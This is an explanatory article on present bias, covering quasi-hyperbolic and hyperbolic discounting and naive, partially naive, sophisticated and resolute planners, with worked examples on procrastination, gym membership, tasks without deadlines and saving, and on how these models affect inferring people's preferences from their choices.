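# Inferring what present-biased people want: naive, partially naive and sophisticated planners as models of choice

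## Present bias, beliefs about one's future self, and learning from choices

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to what happens now over everything that happens later. A present-biased person can sincerely want to start saving next month or give up cigarettes after the weekend, then want to put it off again when the day comes. Economists and psychologists use the idea to explain procrastination, overeating and low savings, and also why people sometimes pay to restrict their own later choices. People with the same bias differ in how well they predict it. One person believes every week that she will start her diet on Monday, while another knows she won't and so keeps no biscuits in the house.

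Both facts make it harder to infer what people want from what they do. The learner, which may be a computer program or an economist with a data set, observes a series of actions, assumes a rule that leads from a person's utilities to her actions, and finds the utilities that would make those actions likely under that rule. Machine-learning researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning, and economists call a closely related method structural estimation. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, call the assumed rule a behavioural model. It is also called the observation model.

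The usual observation model assumes that people choose the best option apart from random slips. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A learner using the usual model will infer that she values smoking. It may predict her next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what she values. The learner therefore needs a model that includes present bias, and an assumption about how well people foresee their own choices, because what a person does today depends on what she thinks she will do tomorrow.

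### The weight on now

The standard formula gives a person's preferences at date t as

U_t = u_t + β(δu_{t+1} + δ²u_{t+2} + δ³u_{t+3} + …)

where u_t is the utility she experiences in period t. The long-run discount factor δ is ordinary impatience, the same between any two neighbouring periods in the future. The present-bias factor β multiplies everything that is not happening now, and lies below 1 for a present-biased person. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.99, the weights on today and the three days after it are 1, 0.693, 0.686 and 0.679. They fall steeply once and hardly at all afterwards. Economists call this pattern quasi-hyperbolic discounting. If β equals 1 the formula reduces to exponential discounting, the textbook assumption.

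*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) illustrates present bias with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. On February 1, virtually everyone would choose the seven hours, but when April 1 comes, most people are apt to put the work off. Suppose that each hour of work gives a person one unit of disutility, that δ is 1 and that β is 0.8. In February both dates lie in the future, so the discounted disutility is 5.6 for the seven hours and 6.4 for the eight, and she prefers the earlier date. On April 1 the disutility of the seven hours is the full 7, while that of the eight hours is still 6.4, so she postpones the work even though she has learned nothing new and dislikes it as much as before. Any β below 7/8 produces the same reversal.

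A person without present bias would not behave this way. If she were impatient enough to postpone on April 1, she would also have picked April 15 in February, because under exponential discounting the relative weight of two dates never changes. Strotz (1956) proved in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* that, among ways of discounting that depend on distance in time, only a constant rate ensures that a person who keeps reconsidering her plan will always confirm it. Postponing would also take absurd impatience. It requires a δ below about 0.9905 per day, which compounds to a weight of less than about 3 percent on utility a year away. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) point out more generally in *Present Bias* that an exponential discounter who cares 1 percent more about today than tomorrow would care about 40 times more about now than about a year from now, which nobody does.

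When a learner fits the formula to data, it matters that the weights apply to utility when a person feels it, and not directly to money when she receives it. Someone with savings or credit can take whichever payment is worth more and spend it whenever she likes, so her choice between a smaller cheque now and a larger one later need not reveal β. Such choices may also reflect mistakes. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) found almost the same steep short-run discounting in tasks that required similar calculations but involved no delay, and they attributed much of it to errors in evaluating complicated options. Choices about when to do unpleasant work are better evidence. O'Donoghue and Rabin cite an experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger that compared money with effort and found present bias only for effort.

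The other detail is the length of a period, which the formula doesn't specify. "Now" might be an hour or a month. If a month's spending adds up thirty daily decisions, each slightly biased, an analyst who treats the month as one period will estimate very strong impatience. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that this estimate would poorly predict a simple choice between utility now and utility in a month.

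A choice reversal does not by itself prove that the present-bias formula is right. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) presents a model with random discounting that can also account for choice reversals.

### What she expects of herself

Researchers who model present bias usually treat a person as a series of selves, one for each date. Today's self has today's preferences and controls only today's action, and later selves choose the rest. To choose well, she has to predict what they will do, and the accuracy of her prediction is distinct from the strength of her bias.

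*Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) represents a person's belief about her future present bias with one number, β̂, which is the β she expects her future selves to have. A sophisticated person has β̂ = β and predicts her own behavior correctly. A naive person has β̂ = 1 and expects that from tomorrow on she will behave as she would now like. A partially naive person has a β̂ strictly between β and 1, so she knows that she is present-biased but underestimates how much.

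When the same woman, whose β is 0.8, predicts in February what she will do on April 1, she multiplies the eight hours by β̂. She expects to do the work on time if 8β̂ is at least 7, which means β̂ is at least 0.875. If her β̂ is 0.9, she confidently but wrongly predicts that she will do it on time. If it is 0.85, she is still partially naive but correctly predicts that she will delay, because her error is too small to matter for this decision.

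Representing beliefs by a single number, β̂, requires simplifying assumptions. The person is certain of her β̂, though a real person might have a spread of guesses. She also thinks her later selves will hold the same β̂, so she never expects to find out that she was wrong. O'Donoghue and Rabin call this "complete naivete about her naivete". They doubted that allowing a spread of guesses, overoptimistic on average, would change their qualitative results. But they regarded it as central that the person does not fully learn her true bias over time, or at least keeps underestimating it case by case. To predict behaviour, the modeller first works out what the later selves would do if β̂ were their true bias, and then finds the best action for today's self, with her actual β, given that forecast. A plan that meets this condition at every date is a perception-perfect strategy.

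O'Donoghue and Rabin allow β̂ to run from β up to 1, as does Sarver (2024) in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, lecture slides that restate their model. This range leaves out anyone who is too pessimistic about herself and has a β̂ below β. A woman with β = 0.9 will do the seven hours on April 1, since 7 is less than 7.2. If her β̂ is 0.8, she expects to shirk, and in February she may pay for a commitment (an arrangement that restricts or penalises her own later choices) that she doesn't need. A learner whose model excludes such people would see the payment and infer a β below 7/8, a stronger bias than she has.

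Everyday behavior offers evidence of both sophistication and naivety, so it doesn't settle which a learner should assume. In 1999, O'Donoghue and Rabin cited alcohol clinics and Christmas clubs, savings schemes that lock money away until December, as signs of sophistication, since a naive person would see no reason to join. They also cited people who repeatedly fail to quit smoking while predicting that they will have the willpower tomorrow, as signs of naivety. Economists still mostly assumed sophistication, partly because they habitually assume correct expectations. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) relies on sophisticated people foreseeing their own bias to recover β and δ from observed choices, and the method does not readily extend to naive or partially naive people.

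### The hyperbolic curve

Papers on reward inference often use a different discount function, from psychology, which gives an outcome at delay t the weight 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means steeper discounting. Evans and colleagues illustrate it with a choice between $100 and $110 a day later. If k is 1 per day and dollars are treated as utility, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so a person takes the $100. If the options are instead on day 30 and day 31, they are worth 3.23 and 3.44 today, so she prefers to wait for the $110. When day 30 comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

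Both functions produce preference reversals. Under the hyperbolic curve, the relative weight of any two dates keeps shifting as they approach: day 2 counts for two-thirds as much as day 1, and day 31 for 97 percent as much as day 30. Under the quasi-hyperbolic formula, it shifts only when the earlier date becomes now. Experimenters can separate the two by delaying every payoff, because only the hyperbolic curve then predicts a departure from exponential discounting. When such experiments find little departure, O'Donoghue and Rabin take this as evidence for the quasi-hyperbolic formula, though they admit that little evidence compares the functional forms directly.

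Hyperbolic discounting also makes partial naivety harder to model. Evans and colleagues define naive and sophisticated planners with a counter for delay. When the sophisticated planner imagines a future choice, she resets the counter to zero, because the outcome will be immediate at that moment. The naive planner lets the counter run on, as if her future self would still use today's curve. This definition has no neat equivalent of a β̂ between the two. Seen from today, the relative weights on dates after a delay of d periods follow a hyperbola with the constant k/(1 + kd) in place of k. The naive planner therefore expects each later self to have a different, milder k, and no single believed k describes her. In the quasi-hyperbolic formula, today's weights on all later dates are already exponential, so believing "my later selves will want what I now want" is the same as having β̂ = 1, and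 partial naivety is a β̂ between β and 1. A modeller could define partial naivety for the hyperbolic curve, for instance by resetting the counter part of the way, but no standard rule exists.

### The planner who sticks to the plan

Skalse and Abate add a fourth possibility, the resolute planner, who chooses the best plan by her initial preferences and carries it out even if her preferences change. In their gym example, buying a membership has a payoff of −1, exercising one period later has a payoff of −16, and the benefit one period after that has a payoff of 30. If a payoff t periods away is weighted by 1/(1 + t), the whole plan is initially worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, compared with 0 for doing nothing. Once she has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, compared with 0 for going home. The resolute planner buys the membership and exercises, the naive planner buys it and goes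 home, and the sophisticated planner never buys it.

Under exponential discounting, all three coincide with the ordinary optimal planner, so researchers using standard methods never had to choose among them. The resolute planner is hard to learn from because her action can depend on how long ago she made the plan as well as on her current situation, so a learner would have to know when the plan began. Skalse and Abate prove that in some environments every resolute plan has this dependence.

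It is unclear whether anyone is truly resolute, in the sense of following a plan merely because it was once the best one. Strotz thought this irrational, and he described two ways people can look resolute without being so. They may have bound themselves in advance, or their upbringing may have trained them to plan consistently. A learner cannot distinguish these cases from a record of kept resolutions alone.

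### From values to probabilities

Real choices are noisy, so the learner needs a model that assigns a probability to each action. The usual one is softmax, in which a person picks each action with probability proportional to exp(α × its value). At α = 0 she chooses at random, and as α grows she more reliably picks the option she values most. In the April example, the present-biased woman values working now at −7 and postponing at −6.4. With α = 1 she postpones 65 percent of the time, and with α = 5 about 95 percent.

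A learner can use the same rule to infer her preferences from her choices. If it wrongly sets β to 1, it values the two options at −7 and −8, and no value of α makes postponing the more likely choice. If she usually postpones, the learner will wrongly infer that eight hours in the middle of April are less unpleasant for her than seven at the start. Evans and colleagues treated the planner's type as unknown and inferred it along with the utilities, k and α.

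Notation varies between fields. Skalse and Abate write β for the softmax parameter and call it a temperature, although a larger value makes choice less random. Reinforcement-learning papers usually write γ where economists write δ. Below, β always means present bias and α the softmax parameter.

### Where the ideas came from

In 1956 Strotz described a naive person, the "spendthrift" who does not notice that he keeps abandoning his plans, and a sophisticated one, who either binds himself or picks the best plan he will actually follow. He worked out the mathematics only for the second. Phelps and Pollak wrote down the β and δ formula in 1968 to study altruism between generations, and in the same decade psychologists working with animals proposed the hyperbolic curve. Laibson's 1994 dissertation applied the formula to conflict within one person, assuming sophistication, and with it present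 bias took hold in economics. Akerlof had already analysed procrastination with naive beliefs in 1991, without this formula. O'Donoghue and Rabin compared the two types side by side in 1999 and introduced β̂ a year later. Fang and Wang (2015) used a partially naive version to study women's decisions about mammograms. At about the same time Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman used naive and sophisticated planners in machine learning to infer what a person values from a handful of her actions.

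## Working out what each type will do

A modeller who knows a person's utilities and her β, β̂ and δ can predict what she will do by working backwards from the last date. The same procedure works for naive, partially naive and sophisticated people, since only the value of β̂ distinguishes them.

### Working backwards

Suppose a decision problem has T dates. At date t the person is in a state s, which records whatever matters for her later choices, such as whether she has finished a task. She takes an action a, immediately gets utility u(s, a), and moves to a state s′ at the next date.

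The modeller begins with what she expects of herself. At the last date there is no future to discount, so a planner with any bias takes the action with the highest immediate utility, and V̂_T(s) stands for that utility. At each earlier date, a planner with bias β̂ would take the action â that maximises

u(s, a) + β̂δV̂_{t+1}(s′)

and the long-run value of her doing so is

V̂_t(s) = u(s, â) + δV̂_{t+1}(s′).

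If chance affects the next state, the modeller averages V̂_{t+1} over the possible states. The second formula has no β̂ because dates t and t+1 both lie in the future for today's self. She expects her future self to choose with a bias towards that self's own present, but she herself discounts t+1 relative to t only by the ordinary factor δ.

Once the modeller has V̂ for every date and state, one more comparison gives the person's actual choice. At date t she takes the action that maximises

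u(s, a) + βδV̂_{t+1}(s′).

A naive person has β̂ = 1. She predicts that she will maximise long-run value in future, so V̂ is the value of the best possible plan, which ordinary dynamic programming would also give. A sophisticated person has β̂ = β. She makes her forecast with the same expression she maximises when she chooses, so she does what she predicted. If β and β̂ are both 1, the person is time-consistent and has no present bias.

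A single value per state is enough only because quasi-hyperbolic discounting weights future dates exponentially. Skalse and Abate allow any form of discounting, so they also have to index each value by the delay from which discounting starts.

The procedure also assumes that the person expects her later selves to share her β̂. Freeman (2016), in *Revealing Sophistication and Naïveté from Procrastination*, points out that this excludes someone who correctly predicts her future preferences but underestimates how naive she will be then.

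O'Donoghue and Rabin assume that a person who is indifferent between doing a task now and later does it now. With that rule and a last date, the procedure yields exactly one prediction. If ties are left unresolved or there is no last date, the sophisticated model can have several solutions.

### An unpleasant task

The standard illustration comes from O'Donoghue and Rabin's 1999 paper. A person must write a report for work on one of the next four Saturdays, missing that day's film at the local cinema. The cinema is showing a mediocre film the first week, then a good one, a great one and finally one with Johnny Depp. Missing them would lower her utility by 3, 5, 8 and 13 respectively. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever she writes it. Her β is ½ and her δ is 1.

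Because the reward is always in the future and the same size, it doesn't affect her choice. Each Saturday she compares the full cost of writing the report now with half the cost of writing it on the day she would otherwise expect to.

A time-consistent person writes the report on the first Saturday, at a cost of 3. The naive person compares 3 with half of 5 and goes to the cinema, intending to write the report a week later. On the second Saturday she compares 5 with half of 8 and postpones again. On the third she compares 8 with half of 13 and postpones again, so she has to write the report on the fourth and miss the Depp film, at a cost of 13. She had not planned to do this until the third Saturday.

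We can predict what the sophisticated person will do by working backwards. On the third Saturday she would go to the cinema, since 8 is more than 6.5, and leave the report for the fourth. On the second Saturday, waiting would therefore delay the report until the fourth, and since 5 is less than 6.5, she would write it right away. On the first Saturday she knows that waiting will delay the report by only a week. Since 3 is more than half of 5, she sees the mediocre film and writes the report on the second Saturday.

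The two women have the same preferences and do the same thing on the first Saturday, but they act differently on the second. The naive woman thinks she is choosing between 5 now and 8 next week, while the sophisticated woman knows that the alternative to 5 now is 13 in two weeks.

With only two dates, the naive and sophisticated types would behave the same way. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) gives an example in which someone can do a task on Thursday night or, at a somewhat higher cost, on Friday night. The paper multiplies present payoffs by a factor b above 1 instead of multiplying future ones by β, which is equivalent if b is 1/β. Both the naive and the sophisticated person put the task off whenever Friday's cost is less than b times Thursday's. Neither has to predict a later choice, because there is no choice left to make on Friday.

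Another way to find the sophisticated plan is to start with the naive one and repeatedly revise it as the person anticipates her own behavior. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) studies this procedure. In the cinema example, the naive person would wait on each of the first three Saturdays. If she knew this, she would see that waiting always leads to the fourth Saturday, so she would write the report on the first or the second, but still wait on the third. If she then knew about this revised plan, she would decide that the first Saturday is too early, since she can rely on herself to write the report on the second. This is the sophisticated plan, reached after two rounds. The paper proves that a finite number of rounds is enough in a class of problems where the task has a fixed cost and each period of waiting adds a fixed penalty.

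### A pleasant task

Now suppose the same person has a coupon for one film, which she can use on any of the four Saturdays. The films give her immediate rewards of 3, 5, 8 and 13, and there are no costs. Each Saturday she compares the full value of that day's film with half the value of the one she would otherwise expect to see.

The time-consistent person waits for the Depp film. The naive person also plans to wait for it, and she skips the first two films because 3 and 5 are both less than 6.5. On the third Saturday she sees the film showing that week, because 8 is more than 6.5.

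The sophisticated person foresees that she would use her coupon on the third Saturday rather than wait. On the second, she would therefore choose between 5 now and half of 8, and she would take the 5. On the first, she chooses between 3 now and half of 5, so she uses her coupon on the mediocre film. O'Donoghue and Rabin liken this to the unwinding of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round.

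| Type | Unpleasant task: date (cost) | Pleasant task: date (reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent | 1 (3) | 4 (13) |
| Sophisticated | 2 (5) | 1 (3) |
| Naive | 4 (13) | 3 (8) |

In both cases the sophisticated person acts before the naive one. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that, for a task someone does exactly once, a sophisticated person never acts later than a naive person with the same preferences. The naive person acts today only if today looks better than every later date, because she believes she can act on whichever later date she likes. The sophisticated person compares today only with the date on which she would actually act if she waited.

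Sophistication thus makes waiting look less attractive. When the cost is immediate, people are tempted to wait, and a more pessimistic view of waiting counteracts that temptation. When the reward is immediate, they are tempted to act, and only the prospect of something better later holds them back. A sophisticated person knows that she will not hold out for it, so she has less reason to resist now.

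Even a small bias can lead to a large loss. Suppose a chore costs 100 to do now, each period of delay adds 10, and a person's β is 0.9. Doing the chore next period feels like 0.9 × 110 = 99, so a naive person waits. Waiting also looks better in every later period, so she puts the chore off until the deadline. If that is thirty periods away, the delay costs her an extra 300. A sophisticated person would accept one period of delay but not two, since 0.9 × 120 = 108, which is more than 100.

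In general, suppose that no single cost or reward can exceed X. When costs are immediate, the sophisticated person's loss in long-run utility, compared with the time-consistent person, is at most X(1 − β)/β. This is about 0.05X when β is 0.95, and it approaches zero as β approaches 1. The naive person's loss can be arbitrarily close to 2X, the largest loss possible, for any β below 1, because she repeats a small mistake that the sophisticated person makes only once. When rewards are immediate, the two bounds are reversed, because the naive person gives in only once and the sophisticated person's unwinding adds up many small steps.

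O'Donoghue and Rabin advise against taking these limits too literally. A little uncertainty about one's own future behaviour might slow the unwinding, and someone who keeps procrastinating may eventually notice the habit. They doubt that either effect is simple, because people can know that their projects always run late and still be optimistic about the current one.

### Where the pattern breaks

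Sophisticated people can behave in ways that look like the opposite of present bias. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, someone must write a paper on Friday night, Saturday or Sunday. The paper is worth 12 if she writes it on Friday and 18 on either other day, and the sports broadcasts she would miss are worth 3, 8 and 13. A time-consistent person writes it on Saturday, for a net value of 10. A sophisticated person with a β of ½ knows that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday. On Friday, she values waiting until Sunday at ½ × (18 − 13) = 2.5 and writing immediately at ½ × 12 − 3 = 3, so she writes the paper that night, a day earlier than the time-consistent person.

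Sophistication does not always hurt when rewards are immediate, either. Suppose that the rewards on three dates are 0, 5 and 1, and the delayed costs are 1, 8 and 0. The third date is best in the long run, with a net value of 1. But when the second date arrives, a person with β at ½ values acting at 5 − 4 = 1 and waiting at only 0.5. The naive person plans to wait for the third date but acts on the second, and ends up with −3. The sophisticated person predicts this and acts on the first date, accepting a cost of 1 for no reward. O'Donoghue and Rabin use this example to show that she will choose the first date even though the third has a higher reward and a lower cost, because acting first is the only way to keep her later self from choosing the second.

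The ordering of the types also fails when a person has to do something more than once. Suppose the films on three Saturdays are worth 6, 11 and 21. With one ticket and β at ½, the sophisticated person goes on the first Saturday and the naive person on the second. If each has two tickets, to use on different days, the naive person goes on the first two Saturdays and the sophisticated person goes on the last two, as a time-consistent person would. If the sophisticated person used a ticket on the first Saturday, she would use the other on the second. By keeping both, she makes sure she still has one for the best film. The backward procedure works unchanged, provided the state records how many tickets she has left.

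### Between naive and sophisticated

Sarver works out the four-Saturday report for a partially naive person. Her actual β is still ½, and only β̂ varies.

On the third Saturday, a planner with bias β̂ would write the report if 8 is at most 13β̂, that is, if β̂ is at least 8/13, or about 0.615. If she expects to write it then, she would write it on the second Saturday only if 5 is at most 8β̂, which requires β̂ of at least 5/8, or 0.625. If she expects to wait on the third Saturday, she would write it on the second for any β̂ of ½ or more, to avoid the cost of 13. The cutoffs 8/13 and 5/8 divide the values of β̂ into three ranges.

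| β̂ | Forecast for date 2 | Forecast for date 3 | She writes the report on | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ up to 8/13 | write | wait | date 2 | 5 |
| 8/13 up to 5/8 | wait | write | date 1 | 3 |
| 5/8 and above | write | write | date 4 | 13 |

A person with a β̂ of 0.55 behaves exactly like a sophisticated one, and a person with a β̂ of 0.65 behaves exactly like a naive one. A person with a β̂ between 8/13 and 5/8 writes the report at once, as a time-consistent person would, although her forecast is wrong. She believes that if she waits she will write it on the third Saturday, and half of that Saturday's 8 is more than the first Saturday's 3. In fact, if she missed the first Saturday, she would put the report off until the fourth.

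Her behaviour therefore changes in jumps as β̂ rises, and not always in the same direction, because β̂ affects both what she expects of a later self and what she expects that self to believe. At 0.62 she is just optimistic enough to think she would write the report on the third Saturday. She acts now because she supposes that her second-Saturday self will share this optimism and feel free to wait. Freeman gives a general version of this example, in which a partially naive person finishes before a fully sophisticated one with the same preferences. O'Donoghue and Rabin found in their 2000 paper that procrastination can also appear and disappear as β̂ rises when people choose among several tasks.

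Sarver proves that, in any one decision problem, a partially naive person can safely be treated as sophisticated if β̂ is close enough to β. But how close it has to be depends on the problem. For every β̂ above β, however near, he constructs a problem in which the partially naive person does far worse than a sophisticated one.

The construction uses costs that grow by a factor between 1/β̂ and 1/β each period. Let β be 0.5 and β̂ be 0.51, and suppose a task must be done within ten days. It costs 1 on the first day, and the cost grows by a factor of 1.98 each day after that. Each day the person would rather wait one more day, because 0.5 × 1.98 is 0.99, which is less than 1. She also expects to act tomorrow, because 0.51 × 1.98 is slightly more than 1. She waits until the last day and does the task at a cost of about 468. A fully sophisticated person does it on the second day at a cost of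 1.98.

The prediction for a sophisticated person can be sensitive to small changes in the setup. If costs grow by half at each date and β is ½, her plan alternates between acting and waiting, counting back from the deadline. She acts on the second date if the number of dates is even and on the first if it is odd, so moving a distant deadline by one date changes what she does now. Sarver calls this pattern strange and potentially unrealistic. He attributes it partly to the solution concept and partly to the fixed horizon and lack of uncertainty. He cites work by Carroll and colleagues in which random costs and an endless horizon give a more natural rule, which is to act whenever the cost falls below a fixed threshold.

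### Joining a gym

The gym example from Skalse and Abate has one decision that depends on foresight and one that doesn't. In a version adapted to a β of ½ and a δ of 1, joining still costs 1 and exercising a period later still costs 16, but the benefit, which arrives a period after that, is e instead of 30.

Once she is a member, she has already paid the joining fee, so it doesn't affect whether she exercises. Exercising is worth −16 + e/2 to her, so she goes only if e exceeds 32. Her β̂ makes no difference because she has no later choice to predict.

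Before joining, she has to forecast that decision. A planner with bias β̂ would exercise if −16 + β̂e is positive, that is, if e exceeds 16/β̂. If she expects to exercise, the long-run value of being a member, V̂, is e − 16. Otherwise, V̂ is 0. She joins if −1 + ½V̂ is positive, which requires that she expects to exercise and that e exceeds 18. She therefore joins if e exceeds the larger of 18 and 16/β̂.

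| β̂ | Joins if e exceeds | Exercises if e exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (sophisticated) | 32 | 32 |
| 0.6 | 26.7 | 32 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 (naive) | 18 | 32 |

Suppose the benefit is 24 for someone whose β̂ is 0.8. She predicts that exercising will be worth −16 + 19.2 = 3.2 to her next period, so she expects to exercise. She values membership at 8, discounts that to 4 and pays the fee of 1. Next period, exercising is worth only −16 + 12 = −4 to her, and she doesn't exercise. If her β̂ is 0.6, she predicts −16 + 14.4 = −1.6, expects not to exercise and does not join. A time-consistent person would join and exercise for any benefit above 17.

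When e is 30, the naive and the sophisticated person each do what they did under hyperbolic discounting. All of these people join and exercise if the benefit is above 32, and none of them joins if it is below 18. In either case, their choices don't reveal their β̂.

In this example, unlike the report-writing one, greater naivety steadily lowers the benefit needed to persuade a person to join, until β̂ reaches 8/9. Beyond that point, the condition that e must exceed 18 sets the minimum. She has only one later choice to predict, so her decision doesn't depend on what she expects a later self to believe.

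The same calculation covers someone who is too pessimistic about herself. With a β of ½ and a β̂ of 0.4, she joins only if the benefit exceeds 40. If the benefit is 36, she turns down a membership she would have used.

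## Solving the sophisticated model when it has several solutions

The film and report examples had a last date and nobody was ever indifferent, so working backwards gave the sophisticated person exactly one plan. Many decisions, such as when to stop smoking or how much to save, have no last date. A sophisticated person can then have several plans that fit the same utilities, β and δ but predict different behaviour.

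### A game between selves

Because a sophisticated person's selves disagree and can only predict one another, economists treat her decisions as a game in which each self is a player who moves once. A plan is a solution if no self would do better by changing her own action while later selves follow the plan. This must hold in every situation a self could face, including those that never arise if every self follows the plan. Game theorists call such a plan a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and a sophisticated person's perception-perfect strategy is one such equilibrium.

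A time-consistent person can also have several best plans, but they all have the same value, so it doesn't matter which she follows. Dynamic programming relies on this. The modeller guesses what each state is worth, finds the best action given that guess, replaces the guess with the value of that action, and then repeats. If δ is below 1, each round multiplies the largest error by δ or less, so the guesses converge to the right values from any starting point.

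Without present bias, this works because the person maximises the same expression that the modeller uses to update the guess. With present bias, she maximises u + βδV, while the update uses u + δV. A tiny change in the guess can then switch her between two actions that she finds almost equally good but that differ greatly in long-run value, so small errors can grow.

### When a later self is indifferent

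Ties can give the sophisticated model several solutions even when there is a last date. In an example that Skalse and Abate call Crossroads, a person can take a reward of ½ now or go on. If she goes on, she can take a reward of 1 in the next period or wait one more period for 2. She discounts a reward t periods away by the hyperbolic factor 1/(1 + t), so when she faces the later choice, the 2 is worth 1 to her and she is indifferent. Seen from the start, the reward of 1 is worth ½ and the reward of 2 is worth ⅔, so the value of going on depends on how her later self breaks the tie.

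Two plans are sophisticated here. In one, she goes on and waits for the 2. In the other, she takes the ½ available immediately, because she would take the 1 if she went on, which makes going on worth no more than ½. If she mixes the plans, following each with equal probability at every choice, going on is worth 7/12, which is more than ½, yet she takes the ½ half the time. The mixture is therefore not a sophisticated plan, although any mixture of a time-consistent person's best plans is also a best plan. The same payoffs cause the same problem under quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β at ½ and δ at 1, where going on is worth either ½ or 1.

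A learner that uses softmax choice needs a single value for each action. Skalse and Abate obtain one by assuming that a person who is indifferent chooses each of the tied actions with equal probability. They prove that exactly one plan satisfies this assumption in every problem with a bounded number of periods. In Crossroads, going on is then worth 7/12 and she always goes on. O'Donoghue and Rabin's rule that an indifferent person does the task immediately has the same purpose and, as Sarver notes, selects one particular equilibrium.

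These rules are conventions, and a real person may not follow them. By Skalse and Abate's definition, the woman who takes the ½ is sophisticated, but under their rule her choice counts as a mistake. The value of going on also jumps when her later self's choice changes. If the last reward were 2.01, her later self would wait, and going on would be worth 0.67. If it were 1.99, her later self would take the 1, and going on would be worth 0.5. A learner that adjusts its estimates of utilities in small steps will meet a jump like this wherever a small change in those estimates changes a later self's choice, even if it never meets an exact tie.

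### A task with no deadline

Suppose a person has a task that lowers her utility by 2.5 on the day she does it. Each day she puts it off loses her another 1, which she feels later. Her β is ½, her δ is 1, and there is no deadline. Doing the task today feels like a loss of 2.5. If she waits and does it d days from now, all the losses are in the future, so today they feel like ½ × (2.5 + d).

| She does the task | Cost as she feels it today |
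|---|---|
| Today | 2.5 |
| Tomorrow | 1.75 |
| In two days | 2.25 |
| In three days | 2.75 |

She will accept a delay of one or two days but not three. If she is sophisticated, she does the task today only when she predicts that waiting would delay it by at least three days. One solution is for her to do it on day 1 or, if she somehow failed to, on day 4, day 7 and so on. On day 1, waiting would mean a delay of three days, so she acts. On days 2 and 3, it would mean a delay of only two days and one day, so she would wait. The same pattern works if it starts on day 2 or day 3, so the same preferences produce three deterministic solutions, in which she does the task on the first, second or third day.

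In another solution, she does the task with probability p on any day when it is still undone. If she waits today, she will do it 1/p days from now on average, so waiting feels like ½ × (2.5 + 1/p). She is willing to randomise only if this equals 2.5, the burden of doing the task today, so 1/p is 2.5 and p is 0.4.

Her long-run cost is 2.5, 3.5 or 4.5 in the three deterministic solutions and 4 on average in the random one. But on day 1 she would most like the solution in which she does the task on day 2, because its cost feels like 1.75 to her then. On day 2 she would most like a solution in which she does it on day 3. If she could choose her favourite solution again each day, she would never do the task. O'Donoghue and Rabin exclude this by requiring that a person's prediction of what they will do on a given date stay the same as the date approaches.

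The deterministic solutions are odd because she does the task on some days and not on others, even though she faces the same situation every day. She does this only because she expects her later selves to follow the pattern. If the modeller requires the same rule for every day, only the random solution is left. No deterministic rule works, because today's self would rather leave the task for tomorrow if she expects her later selves always to do it, and would do it now if she expects them never to do it.

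Skalse and Abate construct a similar case in which someone can repeatedly take a small treat or start on a long path to a large reward. If she expects to take the treat every time in the future, she prefers to start on the path now, but if she expects to start next time, she prefers to take one more treat first.

### The same task for naive people

The naive person expects that tomorrow she will want to do the task immediately, because someone without present bias prefers a cost of 2.5 to one of 3.5. Today, waiting until tomorrow feels like a cost of 1.75, so she waits. She makes the same comparison every day and never does the task.

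The result for a partially naive person depends on how long a delay she expects her later selves to accept. A planner with bias β̂ would accept a two-day delay if β̂ × 4.5 is less than 2.5, that is, if β̂ is below 5/9, and a one-day delay if β̂ is below 5/7.

| β̂ | How often she expects a later self to be willing to act | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| ½ up to 5/9 | Every third day | The task on day 1, 2 or 3 |
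| 5/9 up to 5/7 | Every second day | Never does it |
| 5/7 up to 1 | Every day | Never does it |

With a β̂ above 5/9, she believes waiting will delay the task by at most two days. She is always willing to accept that delay, so she waits forever. A person with a β̂ of 0.55 does the task within three days, while one with a β̂ of 0.56 never does it.

The task is a simple case of the model in O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Choice and Procrastination*, in which a person can choose from a menu of tasks, each with an immediate cost and a benefit in every later period. They consider only deterministic plans and prove that the parameters determine whether she ever does a task and which one she does, so solutions can differ only in the date. Sarver's result for β̂ just above β when there is a deadline has a counterpart here. In any one situation, someone close enough to full sophistication will not put off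 a worthwhile task forever, but for every β̂ above β there is some situation in which a person with that β̂ will.

If people can believe in random solutions, whether the task gets done at all can depend on which solution they believe in. Suppose the person in the daily task believes her bias is β̂ = 0.52. She could then expect her later selves to do the task with probability 0.43 a day, which is the random solution for someone whose bias really is 0.52. With that belief, waiting feels like 2.40 today, compared with 2.5 for doing the task, so she waits, today and every day after. If she had believed in one of the deterministic solutions, she would have done the task by day 3. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that with such random solutions, almost any degree of naivety can cause endless procrastination. They set these solutions aside because they find them unrealistic and because a long but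 finite horizon rules them out.

### Saving

Economists have studied the problem most closely in models of saving, where a person splits her resources each period between consumption and wealth for the next. They look for a saving rule that gives next period's wealth as a function of current wealth. A rule is a solution if today's self wants to follow it when she expects all later selves to follow it too. Economists call this a Markov equilibrium because choices depend only on current wealth, not on how she reached it. This restriction rules out solutions in which later selves reward or punish earlier ones.

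Krusell and Smith (2002), in *Consumption-Savings Decisions with Quasi-Geometric Discounting*, showed that this restriction still leaves infinitely many solutions, even without uncertainty. ("Quasi-geometric" is another name for quasi-hyperbolic.) They built saving rules shaped like staircases, in which wealth climbs from step to step towards a resting point. A wealth level can be a resting point if the gross return on a little more wealth there lies between 1 + (1 − δ)/(βδ) and 1/(βδ). With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.96, this range is 1.06 to 1.49, a net return of about 6 to 49 percent a period. If a person can save at a constant interest rate in this range, any wealth level can be her resting point. As β approaches 1, the range shrinks to the single return 1/δ.

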